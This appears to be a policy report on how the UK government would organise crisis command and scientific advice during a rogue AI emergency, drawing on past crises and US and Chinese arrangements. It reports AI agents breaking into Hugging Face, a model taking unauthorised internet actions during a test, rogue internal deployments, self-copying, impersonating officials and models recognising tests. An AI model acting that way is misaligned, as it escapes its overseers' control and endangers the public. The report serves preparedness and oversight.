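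When it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office leads the response until the prime minister's office chooses one. Because the Cabinet Office also houses the AI Security Institute, it would probably start in charge of a rogue AI emergency and might well remain so. It would have the government's best technical experts and quick access to the prime minister.

Putting the Cabinet Office in charge would have weaknesses too. Sector departments know the companies they oversee and hold many of the powers that a response would need. The Cabinet Office is supposed to settle disputes between departments, which would be harder if it were also leading the response. It is also responsible for getting the civil service to use more AI, so it might be slow to order the government to stop using a system it had just promoted. These weaknesses don't rule out the Cabinet Office, but ministers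 would do better to decide who leads before an emergency than in the first COBR meeting.

### New bodies at the centre

Burnham has created two bodies that might appear to fill the gap. The first, the prime minister's AI Taskforce, dates from July. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) reported that its chair is Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic. Narayan, now AI minister, leads the taskforce, which reports to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. The government announced no emergency authority for it and gave few details of its remit beyond improving public services, spreading the use of AI and helping the economy grow, which are jobs for a policy unit.

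Narayan is the first British AI minister to attend cabinet (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he linked his seat at the cabinet table to the government's duty to keep the country safe. But Ball notes that Narayan attends without being a full member. He could speak for AI policy in COBR, while secretaries of state would answer for energy, telecoms and the police.

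The second body is an AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 while answering questions from senior MPs. He will chair it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The announcement did not explain how the committee would relate to COBR. Under the Amber Book, COBR handles the acute phase of a crisis and should not normally run for longer than three or four weeks. Other cabinet committees then take over if the problem continues, as they did during the pandemic. The new committee could take over from COBR if officials spent months hunting for remaining copies of an AI. It would be most useful, though, if it named a lead department and agreed what should trigger a COBR meeting before a crisis began.

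### Published plans and promised ones

On 12 October 2026 the government acknowledged that its existing arrangements might not be enough. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and said that Britain would need new expertise and capabilities. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute were already working on how to respond to such incidents, but Britain still had no finished public plan for them three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

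Other documents cover parts of the problem. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's July progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the register's topics include national disruption to data infrastructure and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A rogue AI might cause either of these. In the *Module 1 Implementation Update*, part of the UK government's response to the Covid-19 inquiry, officials promised to publish their expectations of lead departments by the end of 2025.

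| Plan or document | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amber Book | Published April 2025 | General procedure for any crisis |
| List of lead departments | Published August 2023 | No AI entry, and still names DSIT |
| National Risk Register 2026 | Published July 2026 | Covers some kinds of damage that an AI could cause |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Promised for 9 December 2026 | Defence against cyberattacks in general |
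| Response to AI agent incidents | Officials announced work on it in October 2026 | The closest match to a rogue AI plan |
| Continuity of Government plan | Exists, but details are not public | Keeps decisions possible if ministers or buildings are out of action |

COBR's staff are well practised at bringing departments together at short notice and recording what ministers agree. The Cabinet Office reported that, in the year to June 2026, COBR supported the response to heatwaves, winter storms, terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. The list includes no AI incident, so the staff have less experience of a crisis in which a company in California may hold the most important information.

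### The United States and China

The US equivalent of a ministerial COBR meeting is the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials and normally chaired by the president's national security adviser. The committee recommends action, but the president decides and can reject the advice of every member. British ministers in COBR instead reach a collective decision that binds them all. The American system can produce a faster decision, but it depends more on one person.

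Below that level, the nearest thing to a plan for a rogue AI is Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Barack Obama signed in July 2016. It divides the response to a significant cyber incident among agencies. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, investigates and pursues the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect and restore their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. For each such incident, the agencies form a joint coordination group, which can include affected companies.

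PPD-41 remains in force unless a later president revokes or replaces it, and none had publicly done so by the end of 2025. The national plan that implements it also dates from 2016, though officials published a draft update in December 2024. The division of labour would still be useful against a rogue AI that attacked through networks. But it assumes an attacker whom the FBI can pursue, and it gives no agency the specific job of working with a developer to stop a model or predict what it will do next.

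The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined these gaps in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), eight months before the Hugging Face intrusion. It found that a few companies held most of the expertise in advanced AI, and that the government relied on them to share information voluntarily. CNAS considered the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan a sound foundation, but thought it left unclear who had the authority to carry out parts of it.

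CNAS recommended making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, the lead agency for AI risks. It also wanted a standing group under the White House science office and the National Security Council to coordinate policy and prepare contingency plans. CNAS called for regular exercises with AI companies and updated playbooks for responding to incidents, and suggested talking to adversaries about how to handle an AI incident in real time. A testing body would bring knowledge of the models, as the AI Security Institute does in Britain, but it would struggle to direct the FBI or the Pentagon. The White House would therefore have to settle any serious dispute.

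China's National Emergency Response Plan, which already covers AI security incidents, puts the Communist Party in charge of the response, with the State Council, China's cabinet, as the highest administrative authority. County and city governments handle less severe emergencies and provinces handle more severe ones, while the central government steps in when a province cannot cope. This chain of command is clearer than Britain's, at least on paper. But dividing responsibility by place and severity works better for an earthquake than for software running in several provinces, and a local official would have to recognise the danger before reporting it to higher authorities.

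### If the leader is unreachable

Britain has no law that says who takes over when the prime minister cannot be reached, so in practice someone senior steps in. The Institute for Government recounts that on 11 September 2001 the Cabinet Secretary, Richard Wilson, chaired COBR until ministers and then the prime minister arrived. When Boris Johnson was ill with Covid-19 in spring 2020, the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, chaired COBR in his place. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, would be an obvious stand-in for Burnham. Her title gives her seniority, but no automatic right to act as prime minister.

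Legal powers are spread among ministers, so an energy secretary with the power to give orders to an electricity company can use it while the prime minister is on a plane. The harder cases are disputes between ministers and decisions so grave that everyone would expect the prime minister to make them. A civil servant acting as chair, as Wilson did, could keep the response moving but would have less standing to overrule a minister. An agreed list of deputies for AI emergencies, stating which decisions each could make alone, would remove much of the doubt about who is in charge.

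American law is more explicit about who comes next. The vice president takes over if the president dies. Under the 25th Amendment to the Constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can also declare a president unable to serve by writing to the leaders of Congress. This procedure is better suited to a president in a coma than to a healthy one who has been out of contact for three hours because the telephones are down.

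### Proving that an order is real

Officials are already easy to impersonate. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. A rogue AI with similar tools could pose as a minister to call off a shutdown, or order one at a hospital to cause confusion. People might also doubt genuine orders because they knew that orders could be forged.

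COBR has some protection against impersonation because people in the same room can recognise each other. The danger grows once an order leaves the room, as it may pass from the secretariat to a department's operations centre, then to a company's head office and finally to an engineer who has never met a minister. The main text of the Amber Book covers how quickly officials should send out actions but gives recipients no way to verify them. The government may have classified procedures for this, but a private data centre would need to know them too.

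The engineer can check that an order is genuine using old and fairly simple methods, such as calling back on a number from a printed list or asking for a code word that both sides agreed on in person. Two officials in different organisations can each confirm the order. A department can sign it digitally with a key stored on an offline device. If none of these methods works, someone can deliver the order by hand. But every check takes time, and an engineer who insists on all of them may give the AI another hour to act.

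It would be sensible to check orders more strictly when a false one could do more harm. Pausing one company's model for an hour is easy to reverse, so a single call-back might be enough. Cutting the power to a city should require confirmation from two people through separate channels. Either way, officials would have to hand out the codes and telephone numbers before an emergency, because an AI already inside the network could read anything they sent over it.

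## How scientific advice reaches ministers in an emergency

Ministers in COBR would have to respond to a rogue AI without understanding in detail how it works. In other technical emergencies, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives COBR one coordinated account of the science, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser explains it at the meeting. SAGE has advised on epidemics, a nuclear accident and volcanic ash, but there is no public record of it advising on an emergency caused by software. Those cases are still the best evidence of how quickly and clearly advice would reach ministers.

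### Calling SAGE together

Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR, the government's crisis committee, can activate the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). As soon as COBR starts work, officials should also consider whether they need SAGE. If COBR has not yet met, however, the chief scientific adviser can call a "precautionary SAGE" to examine a risk that is imminent or getting worse. This would be appropriate if an AI had reportedly copied itself to unknown computers but had not yet damaged anything.

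Officials may have as little as four to six hours to arrange the first SAGE meeting, according to Wainwright (2023), who gave evidence to the public inquiry into Covid-19 as director of the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). GO-Science provides SAGE's secretariat, and at the time a team of about five civil servants kept SAGE ready. They logged when the chief scientific adviser and the stand-ins could not be reached, and gave everyone involved a printed card of telephone numbers that could be read without network access.

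The chief scientific adviser usually chairs SAGE, though a department's own scientific adviser can do so instead. In a health emergency the Chief Medical Officer may co-chair. There is no designated co-chair for an emergency involving AI.

SAGE has no permanent members. The secretariat keeps lists of experts for the risks in the government's classified risk assessment and invites those with knowledge relevant to the emergency. Under the guidance, it should choose the most appropriate experts, not just the easiest to reach, draw on several disciplines, and avoid depending on particular individuals. Experts from industry can take part. Officials from other departments may attend as observers, who can ask questions but do not join the debate. Only experts with security clearance can see secret intelligence, so the secretariat has to agree with intelligence staff what the others can be told.

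### From a question to an agreed statement

COBR commissions SAGE's work, so it chooses the questions. For the more serious risks, GO-Science has already worked with experts to list the questions that ministers are likely to need answered first. SAGE can then review existing data, run models or set up subgroups on particular topics. It can also write option papers that set out the advantages and disadvantages of each technical solution, including those proposed by others.

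During the Covid-19 pandemic, SAGE's official written advice was the minutes of its meetings, written as a consensus statement. The secretariat drafted them, the chairs approved them, and officials usually received them within 48 hours. The practice dates from a 2010 review of the swine flu response, which recommended giving ministers a single rounded statement of the science. A consensus statement is meant to describe the centre of scientific opinion and the spread of views around it, not a compromise that nobody believes. Under the guidance, SAGE should report how many of its experts agree, why the others differ, how confident the group is and what makes it uncertain.

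In COBR, the chief scientific adviser must be able to explain the full range of SAGE's views, including those from unfamiliar disciplines. COBR's summary of the facts also draws on SAGE's written reports. Other officials then combine the science with legal advice and intelligence, while the Treasury is responsible for economic advice.

SAGE advises ministers but does not decide, because its experts consider only part of what a decision involves. They can estimate how likely a power cut is to stop an AI, but they have not assessed whether the order would be lawful or what it would cost. It is also ministers who have to answer to Parliament for the result.

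### What "likely" means

Ministers can misunderstand advice even when the science is right, because people interpret words such as "likely" differently. Dhami (2018) notes that intelligence analysts usually express uncertainty in words, not numbers, and that misunderstandings can build up as one agency relies on another's reports. British intelligence analysts therefore use a fixed scale, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists its seven ranges.

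| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. Defence Intelligence (2023), the military intelligence organisation that developed the first version of the scale in the early 2000s, explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. A "remote chance" can be as high as one in twenty, which is a lot if the threatened harm is a catastrophe.

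Analysts rate their confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. Suppose analysts judged it "unlikely" that an AI had copied itself abroad, but had seen logs from only one data centre. They might have low confidence in that judgement, and a minister would know that further logs could easily overturn it.

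The yardstick is for intelligence assessments, and SAGE has no duty to use it. SAGE stated its level of confidence in some Covid-19 minutes, but not routinely. In a rogue AI emergency, ministers would probably read intelligence reports alongside SAGE's advice, so it would help if both used the same scale.

### Fukushima: fast advice with little information

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the reactor cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. SAGE began work on 13 March and met ten times over the next month. The prime minister wanted to know what to tell British nationals in Japan and the embassy's staff. John Beddington, then chief scientific adviser, called this a fairly straightforward question but said "we had almost no information at that time", according to BCCJ Acumen's *BCCJ Event June 2011* (2011).

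SAGE answered by working out a "reasonable worst case", the worst outcome that could realistically happen. As Beddington described it, in remarks quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK advisor reassures on contamination fears*, an explosion would throw radioactive material about 500 metres into the air. Strong winds might carry it towards Tokyo, but the serious problems would be within 30 kilometres of the reactor. Tokyo is about 250 kilometres away. SAGE agreed unanimously that Britons did not need to evacuate the Tokyo area even in this case, according to the minutes reproduced in *JB's advice about Fukushima*.

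Beddington presented a worst case to the Cabinet on Tuesday 15 March. Wright (2011), in *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor*, reported that less than 24 hours later events had overtaken even Beddington's most pessimistic private forecasts, and blamed this for a significant delay in advising Britons to leave. On 17 March, six days after the tsunami, the Foreign Office told those in Tokyo and further north to consider leaving. Beddington told an embassy briefing the next day that one reason for the change was the state of the plant's used-fuel ponds (Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*).

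SAGE's main conclusion held up, since Tokyo never needed to be evacuated. Its worst case was less reliable, because it depended on which failures the experts thought reasonable to include. *Fukushima Crisis Concealed* (2025) reports that the Japanese government had its own secret worst case, which did include evacuating Tokyo. The Foundation for Science and Technology (2011) recorded that British and American officials agreed the risk to the city was minimal, but the French did not. Assuming the worst would also have been unsafe. Near the plant, the unsafe evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes led to 51 deaths that may have been preventable.

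British agencies had to improvise much of their joint modelling during the Fukushima accident in 2011, and later made the arrangement permanent. The Met Office's *10-years of radiological incident response developments since the Fukushima Daiichi accident* describes a standing group that now gives SAGE estimates of both the most likely and the reasonable worst-case release of radiation. Having both estimates makes ministers less likely to mistake the worst case for a prediction.

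### Volcanic ash: a missing safety limit

A year before Fukushima, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash across Europe. Air traffic controllers closed most British airspace on 15 April 2010, because international guidance was to avoid ash altogether and nobody had agreed how much a jet engine could safely take in. Forecasters could estimate where the ash would go, but without a limit ministers could not use the forecasts to decide which flights were safe. Regulators and engine manufacturers agreed on a limit of two milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, and airspace reopened on the evening of 20 April. SAGE became involved the next day, according to Wainwright's dates.

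The delay was avoidable. Beddington admitted that volcanic ash "wasn't on our risk assessment" and probably should have been, given how often Iceland's volcanoes erupt (*Emergency plans 'need scientists'*). According to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), it had previously been on the risk register, but officials removed it. SASIG (2010) reported that when MPs asked Lord Adonis, the former transport secretary, why Britain was so unprepared, he referred them to the Civil Aviation Authority.

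A committee of MPs concluded that it was "simply not good enough" to seek scientific advice only after an emergency had begun (UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011)). A rogue AI could expose a similar lack of preparation. Scientists might be able to tell ministers how many copies of the AI were running and where, but ministers would still not know whether to cut off a data centre unless somebody had already decided how much risk would justify it.

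### Covid-19: slow escalation and blurred responsibility

GO-Science began monitoring the outbreak in Wuhan on 3 January 2020, and Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, held a precautionary SAGE meeting on 22 January. Meeting early did not lead to quick decisions. Britain went into lockdown 61 days later, on 23 March. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, called the response "too little too late" and said that all four governments in the UK had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat (The Independent's *Covid inquiry latest* (2025)).

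The BBC reported that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading and overestimating their ability to control it. Hallett (2025) found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that scientists did not always know what ministers were trying to achieve or which options they would refuse to consider. John Edmunds, a disease modeller, said his group had been slow to model lockdowns in early March because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The delay left ministers with less evidence about the policy they eventually adopted.

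Requests for advice were often badly organised. Some were too vague to answer, and others called for more detail than the evidence allowed. Departments also bypassed the official route and went directly to SAGE's subgroups, sometimes with "almost impossible timescales". The Chief Medical Officer for England, Chris Whitty, thought it would have helped to have senior scientists and policymakers sort the requests centrally from early on. From March to May 2020 new ministerial groups replaced the usual COBR arrangements, and Vallance found it less clear how scientific advice was reaching them. Advisers seldom heard what had happened to their work, which one said seemed to vanish into "a black hole".

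Ministers also had trouble understanding the advice. Vallance wrote in his notes that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, struggled with the idea of doubling times, which would matter just as much with software that copied itself. Others confused forecasts, which estimate what will happen, with scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and critics attacked the modellers when the numbers did not come true.

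Hallett nevertheless concluded that SAGE had provided high-quality advice under great pressure and needed no fundamental change. She also defended its consensus statements. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup, estimated that reaching agreement delayed advice by "at most two calendar days", and Hallett thought the delay worthwhile in a pandemic. Such a delay would be much harder to justify if an AI had set a deadline for the next morning. The chief scientific adviser would then probably have to brief ministers orally before SAGE had agreed on a text.

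Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling subgroup, objected that SAGE emphasised consensus too much and gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister faced with several scientific opinions would ask the chief advisers which one to believe. The decision would then rest on one person's view instead of one that many experts had tested. Van-Tam was probably right about how a busy minister would behave, but SAGE can keep a single central view and still record serious disagreement beside it. Hallett recommended something close to this, with future minutes that state confidence levels, explain the main uncertainties and give ministers a range of options.

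Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the Inquiry never explored why advisers and ministers accepted mistaken scientific assumptions so uncritically. Heneghan is not neutral, as he was one of the scientists who put opposing views to Johnson in September 2020. The question is still fair, because the system tended to appoint experts who were already known, as Vallance acknowledged.

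### The dispute over "following the science"

Ministers used a version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Critics accused them of hiding behind their advisers. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government decision-making, called the phrase a "shield" for unpopular decisions, and Vallance thought people had wanted to "slightly hide behind this at times". In its closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), GO-Science called the phrase unhelpful to the extent that it obscured the difference between advising and deciding.

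Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister at the time, rejected the charge, saying that scientists had offered advice and politicians had considered it before making the decisions. Vallance accepted that ministers had probably meant only to show that they were listening. Swann described the procedure accurately, but he did not fully answer the criticism, which was about what the public heard. Voters cannot easily hold a minister responsible for a decision that the minister attributes to scientists. Hallett agreed that the phrase had blurred responsibility and may have contributed to the abuse some scientists suffered. She preferred "informed by the science", though she noted that it too leaves out the economic and social considerations.

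Advisers are also accused of the opposite, exceeding their mandate by recommending a policy. Deciding whether to lock down means weighing deaths against jobs and schooling, and expertise in viruses does not qualify someone to make that decision for the country. On this view, SAGE should only describe the evidence.

Ministers cannot choose an option that nobody has explained to them. Edmunds's group stayed well within its mandate when it left lockdowns largely unexamined in early March, but the government was worse informed as a result. Hallett argued that setting out possible measures and advising on them is different from making policy. SAGE's guidance is consistent with this, since it provides for papers on the pros and cons of each option.

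In practice, scientific advice can be hard to separate from a recommendation. If engineers believed that only cutting the power would stop an AI within the hour, telling ministers so would sound much like recommending it. The engineers should still tell them, and say how confident they are and what else the power cut would do. Ministers would then have to decide whether stopping the AI was worth those consequences, and should say publicly that the decision was theirs.

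### L'Aquila: when advisers go on trial

Advisers may also worry about ending up in court. On 31 March 2009, the Italian government's expert commission on major risks met in L'Aquila after months of small tremors around the city. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists do not consider this a sound reason for reassurance. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people.

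In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that the group had assessed the risk poorly and falsely reassured residents, some of whom stayed indoors. Many scientists abroad protested on a different point, that nobody can predict earthquakes. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed this outcome a year later, more than six years after the earthquake.

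The acquittals are only partly reassuring to advisers, because the scientists spent two years with manslaughter convictions. An expert who fears prosecution may decline to advise, or may exaggerate a danger because false alarms seldom lead to manslaughter charges. The case also shows the risk of letting an official improvise a summary of the science on television.

In Britain, SAGE's chair is responsible for following the government's code of practice for scientific committees as far as practicable. The code includes guidance on indemnity, which covers legal costs and damages an adviser might face. For a rogue AI, the secretariat would do well to settle indemnity when experts join its register, because a company's engineer might otherwise need hours of legal consultation before giving advice at the start of the emergency.

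### What the government accepted

The UK government (2026) replied to Hallett's 19 recommendations on 25 March 2026 and broadly agreed with them. Several are relevant to how it would handle a rogue AI emergency.

| Recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Invite the devolved governments to SAGE from the start of an emergency | Already done: their chief scientific advisers can observe from the outset, and take part in some cases |
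| Keep a register of experts, refreshed through open calls | Register exists and GO-Science will refresh it in 2026; open calls are a longer-term ambition |
| Publish technical advice and minutes as early as possible | Agreed that openness matters, but kept discretion to withhold material |
| Give advisers standard terms covering their role, pay and security | GO-Science will update its terms and support by 2027 |
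| Arrange formal cover for a prime minister who is unable to act | Accepted; the prime minister will make the arrangements |
| Design central taskforces for long emergencies | General principles published and a pandemic version drafted |
| Review the Civil Contingencies Act, including its emergency powers | Agreed, as part of a review due by March 2027 |

The promise to arrange cover for the prime minister came from Burnham's predecessor, so Burnham would have to carry it out.

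The government was most guarded about publishing advice. MPs had called SAGE "unnecessarily secretive" in 2011, according to Research Professional News' *Concerns over lack of transparency in UK science advice during emergencies*, and SAGE did not publish its Covid-19 minutes until 29 May 2020. In its reply, the government argued that sharing technical advice in a novel emergency could have harmful results. This argument is stronger for a rogue AI than for a virus, because an AI might read the minutes. GO-Science can set up a separate group of security-cleared experts whose conclusions stay secret. But secrecy would prevent outside scientists from spotting mistakes, so the group would need some members whose job was to challenge the others.

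Some of Hallett's most useful proposals for a fast-moving emergency were outside her 19 recommendations, including stating confidence levels in the minutes, screening requests before they reach the experts, and training ministers and officials in basic scientific concepts. The government said only that it had passed her other findings to its policy teams for consideration.

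## What scientists could tell ministers about a rogue AI

Ministers facing a suspected rogue AI would first want to know whether it was an AI, what it could do, where it was running and whether copies existed. They would also ask whether it could carry out any threat, what a shutdown would break, and how sure the scientists were. Advisers could answer some of these within hours if the developer cooperated, but they might need weeks to confirm that no copies remained. The incidents of 2026 are the best guide to how long the answers would take.

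### The first questions

| Question | Most useful evidence | Who holds it | Answer within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI? | Logs of what agents did and were told to do | Developer and victim | Yes, if a developer recognises its own agent |
| What can it do? | Results of earlier tests | Developer and AI Security Institute | Mostly, if someone has tested the model |
| Where is it running? | Records of computer use and network traffic | Developer, cloud companies, intelligence agencies | On the developer's own machines, probably |
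| Are there copies? | Records of access to the model weights and of data leaving the network | As above | "Yes" is possible, but a firm "no" is unlikely |
| Can it carry out its threat? | What the AI has already broken into, and how the target works | Operator of the threatened system, NCSC | Partly |
| What would a shutdown break? | Lists of customers and the services they run | Data centre owners, cloud companies, departments | Roughly |
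| How sure are you? | Quality and gaps of all the evidence above | The advisers | Yes |

OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face the day after its decisive alert. If no developer recognises the activity, advisers have only weak clues, such as the speed of the activity.

The AI Security Institute's test results would be the quickest source on what the AI can do. The institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But developers also run models they have not released. Anthropic finished training three of these between the summer and early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If one of these escaped, its developer might be the only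 organisation that had tested it.

A developer can list what is running on its own machines, though the list may be incomplete. METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission. Copies elsewhere are harder to rule out, because that means searching every computer the AI might have reached. Advisers could narrow the search by checking how much data had left the developer's network, because the weights of a leading model are a very large file. If too little data had left to contain them, the model could not have copied itself out by that route. This check relies on accurate traffic records, and the AI might still have left smaller programs behind.

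Whether the AI can carry out a threat depends on the target as much as on the AI. If it threatened to poison a town's water, the water company's engineers, rather than AI experts, could tell ministers whether computers controlled the chemicals and whether staff could take over by hand.

A data centre's owner knows who rents its machines, but may not know what the tenants use them for. For example, a hospital's booking system might come from a software supplier that rents computing power from a cloud company, which rents the building. Advisers could probably name the largest customers within hours, but they should warn ministers that the list is incomplete.

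When ministers ask scientists how sure they are, it would help if the scientists said which missing fact could change their answer. If one cloud company has not yet searched its records, for example, a minister can telephone its chief executive.

### The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister

The institute has already given a prime minister written advice about losing control of AI, though the advice concerned a trend, not a live incident. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute's work, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

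Like SAGE, the institute generally informs decisions without making them. When the institute published a survey of AI capabilities in December 2025, the government said the survey was not meant to make policy recommendations (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The institute has also had direct access to Downing Street through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who advised Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, on AI. Leung told reporters that the technology's pace compared with that of governments caused sleepless nights.

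The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. As a result, "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reported that signs of it might appear only after it had begun.

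The directors' main conclusion was that AI capabilities "could" advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that they believed this "though remain highly uncertain", which conveys low confidence, but they gave neither a probability nor a date. "Could" is not on the intelligence analysts' probability scale, so one reader might take it to mean 5% and another 60%. Leaving out a precise figure may be honest in a warning about a general direction, since it would suggest knowledge that nobody has, but a minister deciding whether to cut off a data centre would need a more precise estimate.

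The directors were firmer about safety techniques. They wrote that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The methods may still work, but nobody has shown that they will. How much that matters depends on whether ministers require proof of safety or proof of danger. Aviation regulators require evidence that a new aircraft is safe before an airline can fly it. If ministers applied the same standard to AI, the lack of evidence would be a strong argument for slowing down. If they expected critics to prove the danger first, it would justify little beyond more research.

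The government published the letter within a day, on Monday 30 November, and Burnham read its main conclusion to a committee of senior MPs. At the same hearing he announced the AI Cabinet Committee and four principles for Britain's G20 presidency, including independent verification of how developers manage risks. He said waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too late. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, so he was already working on the subject before the date on the letter. None of the steps he announced required companies to do anything immediately.

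That was a reasonable response to advice about a trend. The letter would be just as accurate a week later, and Burnham could change course if the experts changed their minds. Advice on a live incident can be out of date by the next meeting, and ministers may not be able to reverse decisions based on it. It also has to be specific enough for them to decide whether to wait for more information. Advisers might tell COBR that the AI is likely to be running in two named data centres, that their confidence is low because a third operator has not searched its records, and that they expect that operator's answer by four o'clock.

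The letter would still be of some use in such a meeting. If the institute has no reliable evidence that safety techniques will keep working on more capable systems, ministers should not assume that an escaped AI will stop when told to.

### When the experts work for the company involved

The engineers who built an escaped model are likely to understand it best. Many of them may also own shares in their employer, which may face lawsuits, lose customers or fall in value because of the escape. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* described the sale as possibly the biggest of its kind ever. An engineer whose savings depend on the company might understate an incident, perhaps without meaning to.

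Honest staff can also be wrong about their own systems. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter relevant to chemical and biological risks, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Some company researchers do warn of the danger, however. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest at how carelessly the industry was building AI (thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Former employees like Robinson know the systems and are freer to criticise, but their knowledge goes out of date, and some will have quarrelled with the company.

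Excluding company staff would deprive ministers of the best information. Ministers would do better to ask staff for evidence that others can check, such as logs and lists of machines, and ask outsiders what it means. Everyone advising should declare their financial interests. The outsiders also have ties to AI companies. METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free use of their models. The AI Security Institute also relies on companies for access. Claude Mythos 5 took its unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. If a similar test caused an emergency, the institute would be advising ministers on its own mistake.

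### How far an outsider could check Anthropic's claims

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an outside check can achieve. The 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition. It supported this rating with eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would weaken the evidence for both claims.

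In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

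The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could test its reasoning and see some material that was not public, but they could not search the company's records for evidence the report had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. The review appeared more than nine weeks after the report.

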